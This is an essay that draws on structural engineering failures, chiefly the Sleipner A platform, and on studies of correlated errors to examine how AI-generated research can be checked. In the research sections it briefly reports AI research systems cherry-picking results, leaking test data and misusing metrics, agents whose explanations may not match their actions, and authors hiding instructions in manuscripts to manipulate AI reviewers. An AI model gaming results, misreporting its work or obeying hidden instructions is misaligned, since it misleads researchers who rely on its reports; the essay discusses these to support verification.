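# What structural engineering's response to analysis failures implies for verifying AI-generated research

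## How structures and research claims are checked

Structural engineers have used computers for decades to calculate the forces inside buildings, bridges and offshore platforms. A few structures designed this way failed because nobody caught an error in the calculation in time. One was Sleipner A, a platform that sank off Norway in 1991. Engineers kept using computers but added other checks, most of which are older than computers.

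Research now faces a similar problem. AI systems can take a project from an idea to a finished paper with little human help, and such papers appear faster than people can read them. AI-generated research is research in which an AI system did most of the deriving, experimenting, analysing or writing. It includes mathematical proofs, machine-learning experiments and studies of the safety of other AI systems. The engineers' experience bears on what kind of check could justify trust in this work.

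### How engineers design a structure

The design of a steel beam under an office floor begins with a codified load, which a design code (the rulebook behind a country's building regulations) requires every structure of a given kind to carry. For offices this is typically 2.5 kilonewtons per square metre, about the weight of three large adults. The floor's own weight might add another 3.5, making 6 in total. A beam that supports a strip of floor 3 metres wide then carries 6 × 3 = 18 kilonewtons per metre of its length.

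The engineer next needs a model to calculate the forces this load produces inside the beam. For a beam resting on a support at each end, the bending moment at mid-span, a measure of the load's bending effect, is wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the length. With a length of 6 metres, the moment is 18 × 36 / 8 = 81 kilonewton-metres. The largest bending moment the beam can resist is the strength of the steel multiplied by a number that depends on the shape of the beam's cross-section. If that is 138 kilonewton-metres, the factor of safety, which is the ratio of the load a structure can carry to the load its designers expect, is 138 / 81, or about 1.7. Modern codes usually split this margin into two factors, one that raises the loads and another that lowers the assumed strength.

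Sums like these are called hand calculations. They are short, start from basic principles, and are done without the computer model they check. A curved concrete wall or a roof with thousands of bars needs finite element analysis, a computer method that divides a structure into small pieces and solves for the forces in each. Engineers still work in the same order, but nobody can follow all the arithmetic.

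In *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority*, Lawrence (2023), a director of the engineering firm Arup, credits rigorous codes with practically eliminating building collapses in most developed countries during the twentieth century. But codes lag behind new ways of building. It took a gas explosion at Ronan Point, a London tower block, to expose failings in a whole class of buildings assembled from large panels.

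### Two ways for a calculation to be wrong

Verification is the search for errors in how the computer solves the equations, such as those caused by a bug in the program or by dividing the structure into pieces that are too large. Validation is the search for errors in what the equations describe, which can be wrong even when the computer solves them perfectly. For example, a model may treat a joint as rigid when the real joint turns. Finding these errors requires a comparison with the real world.

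Borthwick, Carpenter and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of understanding computer analyses in civil engineering*, give an example from Cardiff Bay in Wales. Most commercial water-quality programs use a constant die-off rate for sewage bacteria, but measurements in the bay showed that the bacteria die during the day and hardly at all at night. When the model used the measured rates, the predicted pollution depended heavily on the hour of the spill. A constant rate would have shown no difference, so its predictions would be wrong even if the program solved every equation correctly.

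Errors in choosing the model seem to be more common than software errors. Gardner, in *Automation of the design process*, concludes from known engineering errors that correct computation of an unsuitable model causes far more trouble than faulty software. Few failures have been published, so the proportion is uncertain, but the conclusion matters when designing checks because running the same program again will not reveal a badly chosen model.

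Research has its own version of the distinction. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, separate the claim in a paper from the artefact that someone runs (a script, a simulation, a formal proof) and from the verdict that the computer returns. Suppose a paper claims that an identity holds for all numbers, and the script tests it only for a = 2 and b = 3. The verdict "True" is correct about the script and almost worthless as support for the claim. Good software makes the step from artefact to verdict reliable. Nothing in the software covers the step from claim to artefact. Even when both steps are sound, an empirical claim still has to match the ground truth, the actual state of affairs. (Writers on AI tend to use "verification" for all of this at once.)

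After the failures of the computer era, the engineering profession relied on four kinds of check. The first is hand calculation. Borthwick and colleagues want engineers to do simple checks and an initial design before they open the sophisticated model. The second is another model of the same structure, which can serve as an independent check, meaning one done by people or tools that do not share the original work's assumptions, data or methods. The third is a load test, in which engineers put a known load on the real structure and measure how it responds. The fourth is looking for physical signs that contradict the calculation, such as a floor that sags more than predicted or parts that do not fit together on site. Professional bodies also published guidelines that break an analysis into stages, each with its own checks, and some firms use "gateways" that stop a design until it meets set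 criteria.

Lawrence thinks formal checking and review are very unlikely to catch every mistake in a building, and has more faith in teams that start with simple models and add complexity slowly. Engineers design for rare events such as earthquakes and extreme winds, so a flawed building can stand for years before anything exposes the flaw. Lawrence describes an engineer who makes the same mistake throughout a career and retires with an impressive list of completed buildings that all contain it.

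### AI-generated research at the end of 2026

Much of the new work comes from research agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps of a research task on their own, including running code and writing up results. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to June 2026, describes a system called FARS that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. An earlier system, The AI Scientist (2024), cost about $15 per paper. A larger batch came in October 2026, when OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts at once.

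The total amount of AI-generated research is harder to estimate. The best public numbers come from arXiv, the largest of the servers where researchers post papers before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets with the September 2026 submissions. On 1 October it capped submissions at two a month, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the cap applies to the person who submits, not to every author. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

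These totals cover all papers, and Boboris attributes only part of the growth to AI tools. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, ran two AI-text detectors over arXiv papers and found a substantial increase in machine-written text. But detectors assess only the prose, so they can't establish how much of the research was AI-generated. A researcher may do every experiment without AI and let a chatbot write the introduction, or may rewrite an agent's findings in their own words.

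Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, uses the term "verification gap" for the distance between scientific output and our ability to check it, and projects that the gap could grow between 250-fold and 30,000-fold in five years. That projection deserves little weight because it extrapolates the length of the tasks that agents can complete, rather than the number of claims that need checking, and holds human checking capacity constant. There is better evidence that the gap exists. Kong and colleagues find that at every stage, from ideas to code to peer review, AI systems produce plausible work faster than they can show it to be correct. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, argue that checking has become the scarce resource, and that polished prose and figures are now weaker signs of careful work because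 they are so easy to produce.

The most concrete evidence comes from *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), which surveys the public record of 24 automated research systems to see what an outsider could inspect. Twenty of the 24 (83%) release their code. Only nine (38%) release the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's "random" choices) or execution traces that would let someone reproduce a particular run, and only nine report any method for checking that their results are new. The sample is small and mostly from machine learning, and the survey did not test whether the released code still runs. One person classified the systems from the full papers. A second person reclassified ten of them from abstracts alone and agreed with the first in 90% of cases on released materials and 60% on novelty checks, but this measures how repeatable the labels are,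 not whether the first reading was right. Both surveys stop at June 2026, before the large number of mathematical results that autumn, many of which came with stronger checks than a typical machine-learning paper.

### How people check it now

Human reading is still the default way to check research claims. Kong and colleagues regard expert judgement as the most credible way to assess whether a result is new, important and correct, but it is slow, and experts disagree. In one study they cite, the scores of two human reviewers correlated at only about 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Reviewers are also in limited supply. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, and Zong and Zhang note that the 2025 conference needed more than 20,000 reviewers.

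A reader who doubts a human author can ask questions, and the author has a reputation to lose. Mo argues that neither safeguard carries over to AI agents, whose explanations may not match what they did. Faults also may not be visible in the paper alone. Mo cites an audit of two open-source AI research systems that found favourable choices of benchmark, leaked test data, misused metrics and results picked after the fact. The auditors needed the code and the execution logs, which record what the computer ran and what came back, to detect these problems.

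Rerunning a paper's supplied code shows that it produces the stated outputs, but the code can still implement the wrong algorithm. Zong and Zhang place this check in the middle of a series of increasingly demanding ones, starting with a reader's note on what the paper is about. Reproduction goes further by recreating the analysis from substantially the same data and procedure, and independent replication tests the finding on newly generated evidence.

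AI reviewers are cheap enough to use on every paper. In the study that put agreement between humans at 0.41, an AI reviewer's scores correlated with human scores at 0.42. The AI therefore predicted a score about as well as another human would, but this doesn't show that it can find the error in a paper. Kong and colleagues also note that AI judges favour long or confident text and their own style, and that authors can manipulate them with instructions hidden in the manuscript.

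Mathematics has a much stronger option, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a programming language such as Lean. Someone, often another AI system, must first translate the mathematical text into such a language, a step called formalisation. If Lean accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. Lean does not check whether the formal statement matches the author's, and Eigner and colleagues leave that to the person responsible for the claim.

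Claims about the physical world can be checked in a laboratory. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that feed their results back into the next step of the research, but only one, a 2020 materials-science system called CAMEO, used an outside measurement to decide what to try next. Most of the others used an internal score. For research done entirely on computers, a partial substitute for the laboratory is a held-out test, which uses data or tasks that the people or systems behind the result never had.

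The surveys rank these checks differently, for different purposes. Ding and colleagues rank them by how hard it is for a system to pass with a wrong result. They put proof checkers first, executable tests second, physical experiments third, human experts sixth of eight, and a model's opinion of its own work last. Kong and colleagues put experts first for judging novelty and significance. A false proof won't pass a proof checker such as Lean, however persuasive it is, but passing doesn't show that the theorem is important.

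### Four questions for any check

A check should take much less work than redoing the original. A shopper who rounds each price to the nearest pound and adds them up mentally will notice being charged £80 for £50 of groceries. The sum misses errors of a few pence, but that is acceptable because it takes only seconds. If a check takes as much work as the original, people will use it on a few important results and accept the rest unchecked.

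A check can share the error it is meant to catch. If two friends miss a train because they both read the same out-of-date timetable, their agreement about the departure time was no evidence that it was right. Two checkers' errors are correlated when they occur on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Correlated errors can make a large number of checks worth little more than one.

Checking is also easier when people agree on what counts as failure. They can usually agree on whether a step in a proof fails, but they can argue at length about whether a safety assessment is wrong, because it is an overall judgement, drawn from many pieces of evidence, of how likely an AI system is to be safe.

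Finally, checks differ in whether their results arrive before anyone relies on the claim. Measuring tyre pressure at home and having a blowout on the motorway both reveal a soft tyre, but only the measurement gives the driver time to act. For research, this deadline is hard to set because other people and research agents can start building on a paper as soon as it is online.

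## Hand calculation: the Sleipner A platform and proofs reworked by people

Statoil, Norway's state oil company, ordered the Sleipner A platform for natural gas production in the North Sea. Its deck was to stand on a 110-metre-high concrete base made of a cluster of 24 hollow cells, four of which continued upwards as shafts. Norwegian Contractors built the base near Stavanger. The company had already delivered eleven bases of the same type, some much larger.

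To install the deck, the builders had to lower the base until it was almost under water, about 20 metres deeper than it would stand at sea. On the morning of 23 August 1991, it was about 5 metres short of that depth when the people aboard heard a loud bang. Almost 1,000 tonnes of water a minute poured into one of the shafts, far more than the pumps could handle. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), all 22 people got off unhurt in the 18 minutes before the base sank. In *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (2000), Collins, Vecchio and colleagues put the total loss at about $700 million.

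The cells had curved outer walls, but the walls between them were straight, leaving small triangular spaces called tricells where the walls met. The tricells were open at the top, so the sea filled them. The drilling shaft on the other side of the wall held air, so the wall carried the full water pressure on one face. Statoil's investigators looked at 24 other explanations before concluding that a tricell wall had broken, and Norwegian Contractors confirmed the cause with full-scale tests of eight sections.

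### Two errors in the same direction

Water pressing on a wall bends it and produces shear, a force that tends to slide one slice of the wall past the next. Shear is greatest where the wall meets its supports. Concrete alone resists it poorly, so designers add stirrups, steel bars that run through the thickness of the wall and tie its two faces together. In Sleipner's tricell walls, the stirrups stopped just below the place that failed, because the designers had underestimated the shear there and overestimated the wall's strength.

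The force came from a finite element model that divided the whole base into 23,000 pieces. The investigators found that the model underestimated the shear by 47%, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991). *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), from the engineering-analysis association NAFEMS, puts the underestimate at 45%, and Wackers's *Resonating Cultures* (2004), a study based on interviews with the designers and on internal reports, puts it at 43%.

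The wall's calculated strength came from a formula in the 1977 Norwegian concrete code. Compression along a wall helps it resist shear, but the formula greatly overestimated this effect. It predicted that the wall would fail under 120 metres of water, almost twice the real figure. American rules had influenced the Norwegian code, and *The Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Selby, Vecchio and Collins, 1997) called the American provisions "very unconservative", meaning that they erred on the unsafe side.

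Collins and Vecchio studied the failure for the firm that had done the detailed design. Their own program, which used a model of concrete developed from laboratory tests, predicted failure at 62 metres. They already knew roughly what the answer should be, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a forecast would have been, though they report that it came from the first run. These are the depths of water that matter, measured above the part of the wall that broke:

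| Metres of water | What happens at this depth |
|---|---|
| 62 | The wall fails, in the later analysis |
| 65 | The wall failed in the fjord (an estimate) |
| 70 | The wall had to hold safely |
| 105 | The wall should fail no earlier than this, for a factor of safety of 1.5 |
| 120 | The wall fails, by the design code's formula |

### Half the load at each end

An engineer can find the correct shear with a few lines of arithmetic. NAFEMS's published figures imply a wall 5 metres long, so a horizontal strip 1 metre high has an area of 5 square metres. Sea water pressure increases by about 10 kilonewtons per square metre for each metre of depth, so at 70 metres it is about 700 kilonewtons per square metre. The water therefore pushes on the strip with a force of 700 × 5 = 3,500 kilonewtons.

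The strip doesn't move, so its supports must push back with 3,500 kilonewtons in total. Both ends are alike and the pressure is even, so each end carries half, or 1,750 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 175 tonnes. The computer model would have given about 930 kilonewtons per end, 53% of the correct value. The two ends together would then resist only 1,860 kilonewtons, leaving nearly half of the water's push unbalanced.

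This balance of forces is called equilibrium. The calculation uses only the load, the length of the wall and its symmetry, so an error in the strength of the concrete, the amount of steel or the way the designers divided the wall into pieces can't affect it.

NAFEMS's hand calculation gives the shear in the wall exactly, but the bending moment and compression only approximately. The moment at each end of the wall depends on how far the corner of the tricell turns under load. The calculation assumes that the corner doesn't turn, and gives a moment about 14% higher than a detailed computer model does, which errs on the safe side. It puts the compression along the wall roughly a tenth too low.

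A finite element program calculates how far the corners of each piece move, then uses those movements to derive both the forces at the corners and the stresses inside. In NAFEMS's model, the corner forces gave the correct shear however large the pieces were, but the stresses did not, and they were especially inaccurate when the pieces were out of square. When NAFEMS rebuilt the wall with distorted pieces similar to the originals, the shear from the stresses was in error by about 48% at the point where the program calculates stress, and by 62% if an engineer took that figure as the peak at the end of the wall.

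The same detail limits a check that many engineers use every day. In *Error Checking and the Black Box*, an article for practising engineers, Jones recommends adding up the loads in all the columns under a floor and comparing the total with the load on the floor. This will expose a missing load, but it would probably not have exposed the Sleipner error, because totals taken from the corner forces would have balanced. An equilibrium check has to use the same numbers the designers use to size the steel.

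### Why nobody checked that wall

Sleipner's designers made hand checks, but they relied on software to identify where these were needed. The design programs checked several thousand locations under several hundred load combinations and listed the critical ones, which engineers could check by hand. The calculations underestimated the force at the ends of the tricell walls and overestimated their strength, so those ends never appeared on the list.

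An engineer could also have chosen which locations to check from the record of trouble on earlier platforms, and would then have started with the tricell corners. Wackers describes how cracks had formed in these corners on the Statfjord A platform in the 1970s. Norwegian Contractors then changed the shape of the corners on later platforms and added bent steel bars across them to stop cracks from spreading. On Sleipner the designers replaced the bent bars with straight ones, about a metre long with a plate at each end, which were easier to place and already in stock.

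Formal quality assurance missed the problem too. Norwegian Contractors wrote a manual to national standards, and an outside firm, Veritec, reviewed the documents that Statoil selected for it. Veritec raised concerns about long, narrow pieces in the computer model. Two consultants then reviewed the irregular pieces and recommended changes to some of them. They left the pieces in the tricells unchanged. Those had angles 13 and 26 degrees out of square, and the team's handbook reported generally good results up to 45 degrees. The reviewers checked whether the model followed accepted practice, and it did. Nobody compared the model's shear with half the load on the wall.

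Wackers argues that it is therefore wrong to speak of an error at all. One professor said in an interview that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the results were impossible. Wackers replies that the mistake looks obvious only to people who already know which wall broke. The designers had thousands of locations to consider, no rule prohibited their choices, and reviewers had approved similar pieces on an earlier platform. This is a persuasive explanation of how competent people missed the problem. But the ends of the wall had to carry the whole load, whatever the handbook allowed, and someone could have compared the computed shear with that load before the concrete was poured.

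The Norwegian Petroleum Museum reports that the same error was in the base of a second platform, Draugen, which Norwegian Contractors was building for Shell at the time. Shell stopped work for about three months while its own staff and outside experts reanalysed the base.

### Whether the sum would have saved the platform

NAFEMS concludes that hand calculation would have been sufficient for the design, without finite element analysis. Collins and colleagues recommend that engineers always do simple hand calculations, however sophisticated the software. The popular version of the story goes further and claims that five minutes of arithmetic would have saved $700 million.

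A hand calculation that used the design code's strength formula would have repeated the formula's error, as the computer design did. Suppose an engineer had found the correct shear of 1,750 kilonewtons and then used the formula to find the strength of the wall. By the formula, the wall would fail at 120 metres, and the requirement was 105. The wall would have passed with a factor of safety of 120 / 70, or about 1.7, but it would still have broken at 65 metres.

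Statoil's investigators also doubted that calculating the forces correctly would have been enough, because the corner joint needed its own detailed analysis. Holand (1997), in *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident*, likewise blames two simultaneous errors, one in the analysis and one in the arrangement of the steel. Collins and colleagues calculated that the wall could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the stirrups had continued upwards, or if the straight bars had been half a metre longer. Either change would probably have kept the base afloat that morning, but the wall's capacity would still have been well below 105 metres of water.

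Even so, the hand calculation would have made the error more likely to be caught. Because the shear was underestimated by about half, the calculated margin was somewhere above 3, at least twice what it should have been. The correct shear would have reduced it to 1.7. That is close enough to the limit of 1.5 to make the wall a natural candidate for a second look, especially in a structure so sensitive to weight that its designers specified some walls at 490 millimetres rather than 500.

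A cruder estimate of strength would have given a clearer warning. NAFEMS's figures imply a wall 0.55 metres thick. Spread over that thickness, 1,750 kilonewtons produces a stress of about 3.2 newtons per square millimetre. The basic American formula, with no credit for compression, allows only about 1 to 1.5 for high-strength concrete without stirrups. An engineer who distrusted the credit and left it out would have put in stirrups. So the hand calculation could have prevented the loss if the engineer had worked out both the strength and the force from basic principles.

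The second Sleipner base is better evidence for hand methods. Correcting the software would take a long time, and the delay was costing perhaps $1 million a day in lost gas production. According to Collins and colleagues, the engineers went back to the slide-rule methods used for the first platforms 20 years earlier. By the time new computer results arrived, they had designed the whole base by hand and built most of it. Wackers instead reports that the new base followed the original design with thicker walls and better corners, and that engineers checked the computer's results manually. The two accounts may describe different parts of the same project.

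The deck went on in April 1993 and gas deliveries began on schedule. Hand calculation was only part of the reason. Lindberg, in *Sleipner A GBS*, notes that the new base had larger safety margins and much more reinforcement. Extra steel makes up for a good deal of error in a rough calculation. Wackers also mentions full-scale tests before the base took on each new load.

### Recognising a wrong answer

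A check by hand also depends on the person doing it. Huston (2007), in *Are We Relying Too Much on Computers?*, describes a question from a US structural engineering exam. Candidates received computer output for a simple two-storey frame and had to decide whether anything was wrong with it. Of more than 400 answers, under 5% judged it correctly. The graders' model solution gave seven independent ways to check the output, including a rough estimate of how far the frame would sway.

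Guessing yes or no would have been right more than 5% of the time, so the graders presumably wanted a reason as well as a verdict. The figure is best read as the share of candidates who could show whether the output was right. Time pressure in the exam may have lowered it, but that hardly excuses some of the other answers. When candidates calculated how far a 30-foot timber beam would sag, their results ranged from 72 inches to less than the width of an atom, and nobody questioned either extreme. Many of the candidates had four years of university and four of practice.

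Huston blames the speed of modern software. When a calculation took days, a poor first guess wasted a lot of time, so engineers learned to estimate the answer before they began. Now they can change a beam and rerun the model in seconds. The explanation is plausible, but the editorial has no results from older engineers on the same question, so it doesn't show that they would have done better. Jones suggests doing enough rough work at the start to know approximately what the answer should be, a remedy that works for either generation.

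This advice applies to people who read AI-generated research. Estimating the likely size of an effect before opening the results gives them something to compare the results with. If they see the agent's number before making an estimate, they will find it easy to think of reasons why it is about right.

### What plays the part of equilibrium in research

Equilibrium is a useful check because it needs few inputs, applies whatever method produced the answer, and shows conclusively that a result is wrong when the result violates it. Some research results must satisfy similar constraints. A chemist can't recover more of an element than went into the reaction, and the subgroups in a medical trial have to add up to the total number of patients.

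A similar calculation can check claims about training an AI model. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter (adjustable value) for each token (word fragment) it trains on. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second would need at least 120,000 seconds, or 33 hours. If a research agent reports training such a model on one of these chips in two hours, something in the report is wrong.

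Reported averages can be checked with even less work. Nick Brown and James Heathers described the method in *The GRIM Test* (2017). GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". Suppose that 25 people each give a whole-number rating from 1 to 7, and a paper reports an average of 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 25 × 3.47 is 86.75. The nearest possible totals, 86 and 87, give averages of 3.44 and 3.48, so the ratings can't average 3.47.

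Brown and Heathers went through 260 psychology articles and found 71 that they could check with a test that needs only a calculator and the published paper. About half of these, 36, contained at least one impossible average. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets, all of which confirmed at least one reporting error.

The test catches fewer errors as the sample grows. With 25 people, only 25 of every 100 two-decimal averages are possible, so a randomly mistyped average has a 75% chance of failing. With 80 people the chance drops to 20%, and with 100 or more every two-decimal average is possible, so the test catches nothing. The reader also has to know exactly what the number describes. A model's score on a 200-question test must be a multiple of 0.5%, so 73.3% is impossible for a single run but possible as an average over three runs, because 440 correct answers out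 of 600 is 73.3%.

For AI-generated research, this kind of arithmetic will catch a table that a language model made up, but not averages that an agent correctly computed from invented data, or from real data with the wrong method, because those numbers are consistent with one another.

Readers also have to decide which results to recheck by hand, and they can repeat the mistake made at Sleipner. The agent that produced a paper often writes its list of limitations too. If readers recheck only the results on that list, the system that may have made an error also determines where they look for it. It is safer to choose results at random, or to start with the ones the conclusion most depends on.

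### A proof reworked by two specialists

Mathematics and theoretical computer science have stricter constraints. Suppose a paper claims a method that always sorts five items with six yes-or-no comparisons. Five items can come in 120 different orders, but six comparisons have at most 2⁶ = 64 outcomes, so the method can't tell all the orders apart and the claim is false, no matter how long the proof is.

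A result from October 2026 concerned 3SUM, a problem where no such shortcut was available. The task is to find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, 1, 2, 5, 9 the answer is yes, because −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. The standard method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and computer scientists had long assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. They made a similar assumption about the exponent of 3 for finding the shortest route between every pair of places on a map. Many other results in the field depend on one of these assumptions.

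Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, and the two computer scientists simplified and strengthened it.

A quick constraint barely tests this claim. Any method for 3SUM has to read the whole list, so the exponent can't be below 1, but the claimed exponent is 1.9992. Timing a program wouldn't settle the claim either. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent reduces 10¹² steps by about 1%, and the exponent leaves out fixed multipliers whose effect could be far larger than that saving. An experiment could check individual answers by adding up three numbers, but only the proof can support a claim about lists of every length.

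Someone reading a proof to approve it may pass over a step that looks standard. To rework the proof by removing that step or getting a stronger result from it, they have to understand what the step contributes. Simplifying the proof also gives the next reader a shorter argument to check, much as a hand calculation gives an engineer something shorter to check than a computer model.

The check was not fully independent, because the two specialists started from the model's argument and could have carried over a mistake. A proof checker such as Lean would reduce that risk. The larger obstacle is the work involved. Finding the shear in a tricell wall takes a few minutes, while reworking a proof like this one requires experts in the field and is more like redesigning the whole base. Few of the 719 manuscripts that OpenAI released in the same month are likely to get this much attention.

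### Claims with no balance to check

Most empirical claims have no proof to rework and no calculation that determines the answer. Suppose a research agent reports that a new training method reduced a model's false answers from 20% to 16% on a test of 500 questions. That is 100 wrong answers before and 80 after, both whole numbers, so the arithmetic is consistent. It would be just as consistent had the agent reported 99 or 110 wrong answers after training. The load and the length determined the shear in the tricell wall, but no similar calculation determines how much a training method should help.

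Suppose the agent tried 40 versions of the method, none of which had any effect, and reported the best. With 500 questions and a true error rate of 20%, chance moves the score by about 1.8 percentage points either way in a typical run. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 40 will usually beat the average by about 4 points, which equals the entire reported improvement. A reader couldn't distinguish this from a real effect using only the published figures. They would need the execution log, to count the versions, or a new set of questions, to retest the best one.

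## A second model: when independent checkers make the same mistake

The design code's strength formula predicted that the Sleipner wall would hold, but Collins and Vecchio's later analysis, which used a different theory of concrete, predicted that it would fail. A second model is useful when it is right where the first is wrong, so engineers often ask another team to build one for an important structure.

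In *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken* (1976), Matousek and Schneider surveyed about 800 structural failures and judged that the next person to read the documents, or an extra check, could have caught many of the errors. Such judgements are easier to make in hindsight, as Wackers objected in the case of Sleipner.

A reviewer may also repeat or overlook an engineer's mistake. According to *Human Error and Structural Engineering* (Brosnan, 2008), engineers in the same firm usually have similar education and experience, so they tend to agree about technical questions, including the ones they get wrong. Reviewers also find mostly what they look for. An engineer checking hundreds of pages of calculations can overlook a basic flaw in the design, just as someone reading a novel for spelling mistakes loses track of the plot. Brosnan recommends two separate passes through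 the documents, one for the numbers and one for the concept.

### How much a second checker adds

Suppose that each of two checkers misses an error with probability q. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability q × q. If the misses have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the two always miss the same errors, the probability that both miss is

q² + rq(1 − q)

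The first term is how often both checkers would miss an error by coincidence alone. The second is the excess over coincidence, and it follows from the definition of correlation. When both checkers have the same miss rate q, r is the excess divided by its largest possible value, q(1 − q).

If each checker misses 10% of errors, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation r | Errors that both miss | Chance that the second misses an error the first has missed |
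|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second checker finds 90% of all errors but only 45% of those the first missed, so 5.5% of all errors go undetected. A second checker who missed half of all errors, but independently of the first, would leave slightly fewer undetected (10% × 50% = 5%).

Adding more checkers may not help either. Suppose that about 5.3% of errors are of a kind that everyone misses, and each checker independently misses 5% of the rest. One checker then misses 10% of errors, two together miss 5.5%, and three miss 5.3%. A hundred checkers would still miss 5.3%. (Pooling many studies that share a flaw runs into the same limit.)

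### Sixty-six forecasts for one slab

In 2015 engineers at the University of Toronto cast a strip of concrete slab 4 metres thick, similar to the foundations under some tall buildings. It spanned 19 metres and weighed 48 tonnes, and the longer part of the span had no stirrups. Before loading it, they invited other engineers to predict the load that would break it.

The strip failed at 685 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 70 tonnes. *Shear Behaviour of Thick Slabs* (Collins, Quach and Bentz, 2020) reports that half of the 66 forecasts were between 1.5 and 5.5 times too high. *Prediction of Shear Failure of Large Beam Based on Fracture Mechanics*, by the winners, Cervenka, Cervenka and colleagues, gives the lowest and highest forecasts.

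| Load in kilonewtons | Source |
|---|---|
| 250 | Lowest forecast |
| 675 | Canadian building code and American highway bridge code |
| 685 | Measured |
| 745 | Winning forecast |
| 2,615 | American building code for concrete, 2014 edition |
| 3,773 | Highest forecast |

The American building code's formula dated essentially from 1963 and was based on beams with an average depth of only 34 centimetres. Its prediction was about 8% too high for a 30-centimetre beam cast from the same concrete as the big strip, but 3.8 times too high for the strip itself. Cracks in a deep slab open wider at mid-depth, and a wide crack transmits less force between its rough faces, so thick slabs fail at lower stresses. The 2019 edition of the code accounts for this and predicts a cautious 394 kilonewtons for the strip.

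Two engineers who both used the 2014 formula would have agreed on 2,615 kilonewtons and been badly wrong. Two entrants picked at random would probably have disagreed, so a client would at least have known that someone had made a mistake. But the client couldn't have fixed the problem by taking the middle forecast, which was about one and a half times the true strength.

The Canadian code and the American bridge code both predicted 675 kilonewtons and were right to within 2%. But they rest on the same theory of cracked concrete, which Collins helped to develop, so their agreement is little more evidence than a single prediction would be. The theory's test record is a better reason to trust it. In 20 Toronto tests on specimens of very different sizes, the measured strength averaged 1.08 times the Canadian code's prediction.

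Xu, Dönmez and colleagues (2023) object in *What We Can and Cannot Learn from a Single Shear Test* that contests like this are "in essence, a lottery". The organisers gave entrants the concrete's compressive strength but not its tensile strength or the energy needed to crack it, both of which affect the result. For a similar beam tested at Berkeley in 2021, Xu and colleagues ran their own model with three realistic sets of values for these missing properties. The predicted strengths were 511, 673 and 884 kilonewtons, between 3% and 79% too high. They estimated that a single forecast had about a 0.9% chance of being as close as the Berkeley winner's, which was off by 2.7%. If the 59 entries were independent, the chance that at least one would come that close was about 40%.

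This is a good reason not to read much into who won. The success of the best of 66 forecasts is partly due to luck, like that of the best of 40 versions of a training method. After the contest, Cervenka and colleagues found that one version of their model predicted between 646 and 906 kilonewtons, depending on the size of the pieces they divided the slab into. But missing data can't explain most of the spread, because the highest prediction in Toronto was 15 times the lowest, compared with 1.7 times in Xu and colleagues' example.

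### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Measuring how often two forecasters fail together takes many forecasters and many cases. A contest about one slab has only one case, but a software engineering experiment published in 1986 had many checkers and many cases. It tested N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

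In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program.

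Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. The published failure rates imply that if the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on only about 126. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

Programs failed together even when their programmers worked far apart. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. The correlation formula gives an r of only about 0.22 for this pair. When failures are rare, q² is so small that even a weak correlation accounts for nearly all the joint failures.

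Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. The program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer remembered only one of these angles. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. The programmer with the most relevant professional experience made several of the same mistakes as the others. The programmers also gave very similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

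Other joint failures came from apparently unrelated faults in different parts of the programs. Certain inputs were difficult, and programmers mishandled them in different ways. These failures are harder to prevent, because two people told to use different methods may still fail on the same cases. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that small differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce these failures.

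Supporters of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis and his former students, blamed the result on casual programming methods. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that researchers led by a NASA scientist had since analysed 20 programs written with a method close to Avizienis's, and that those programs' failures weren't independent either. Both experiments used fairly small programs, so the exact amount of correlation may not carry over to other work.

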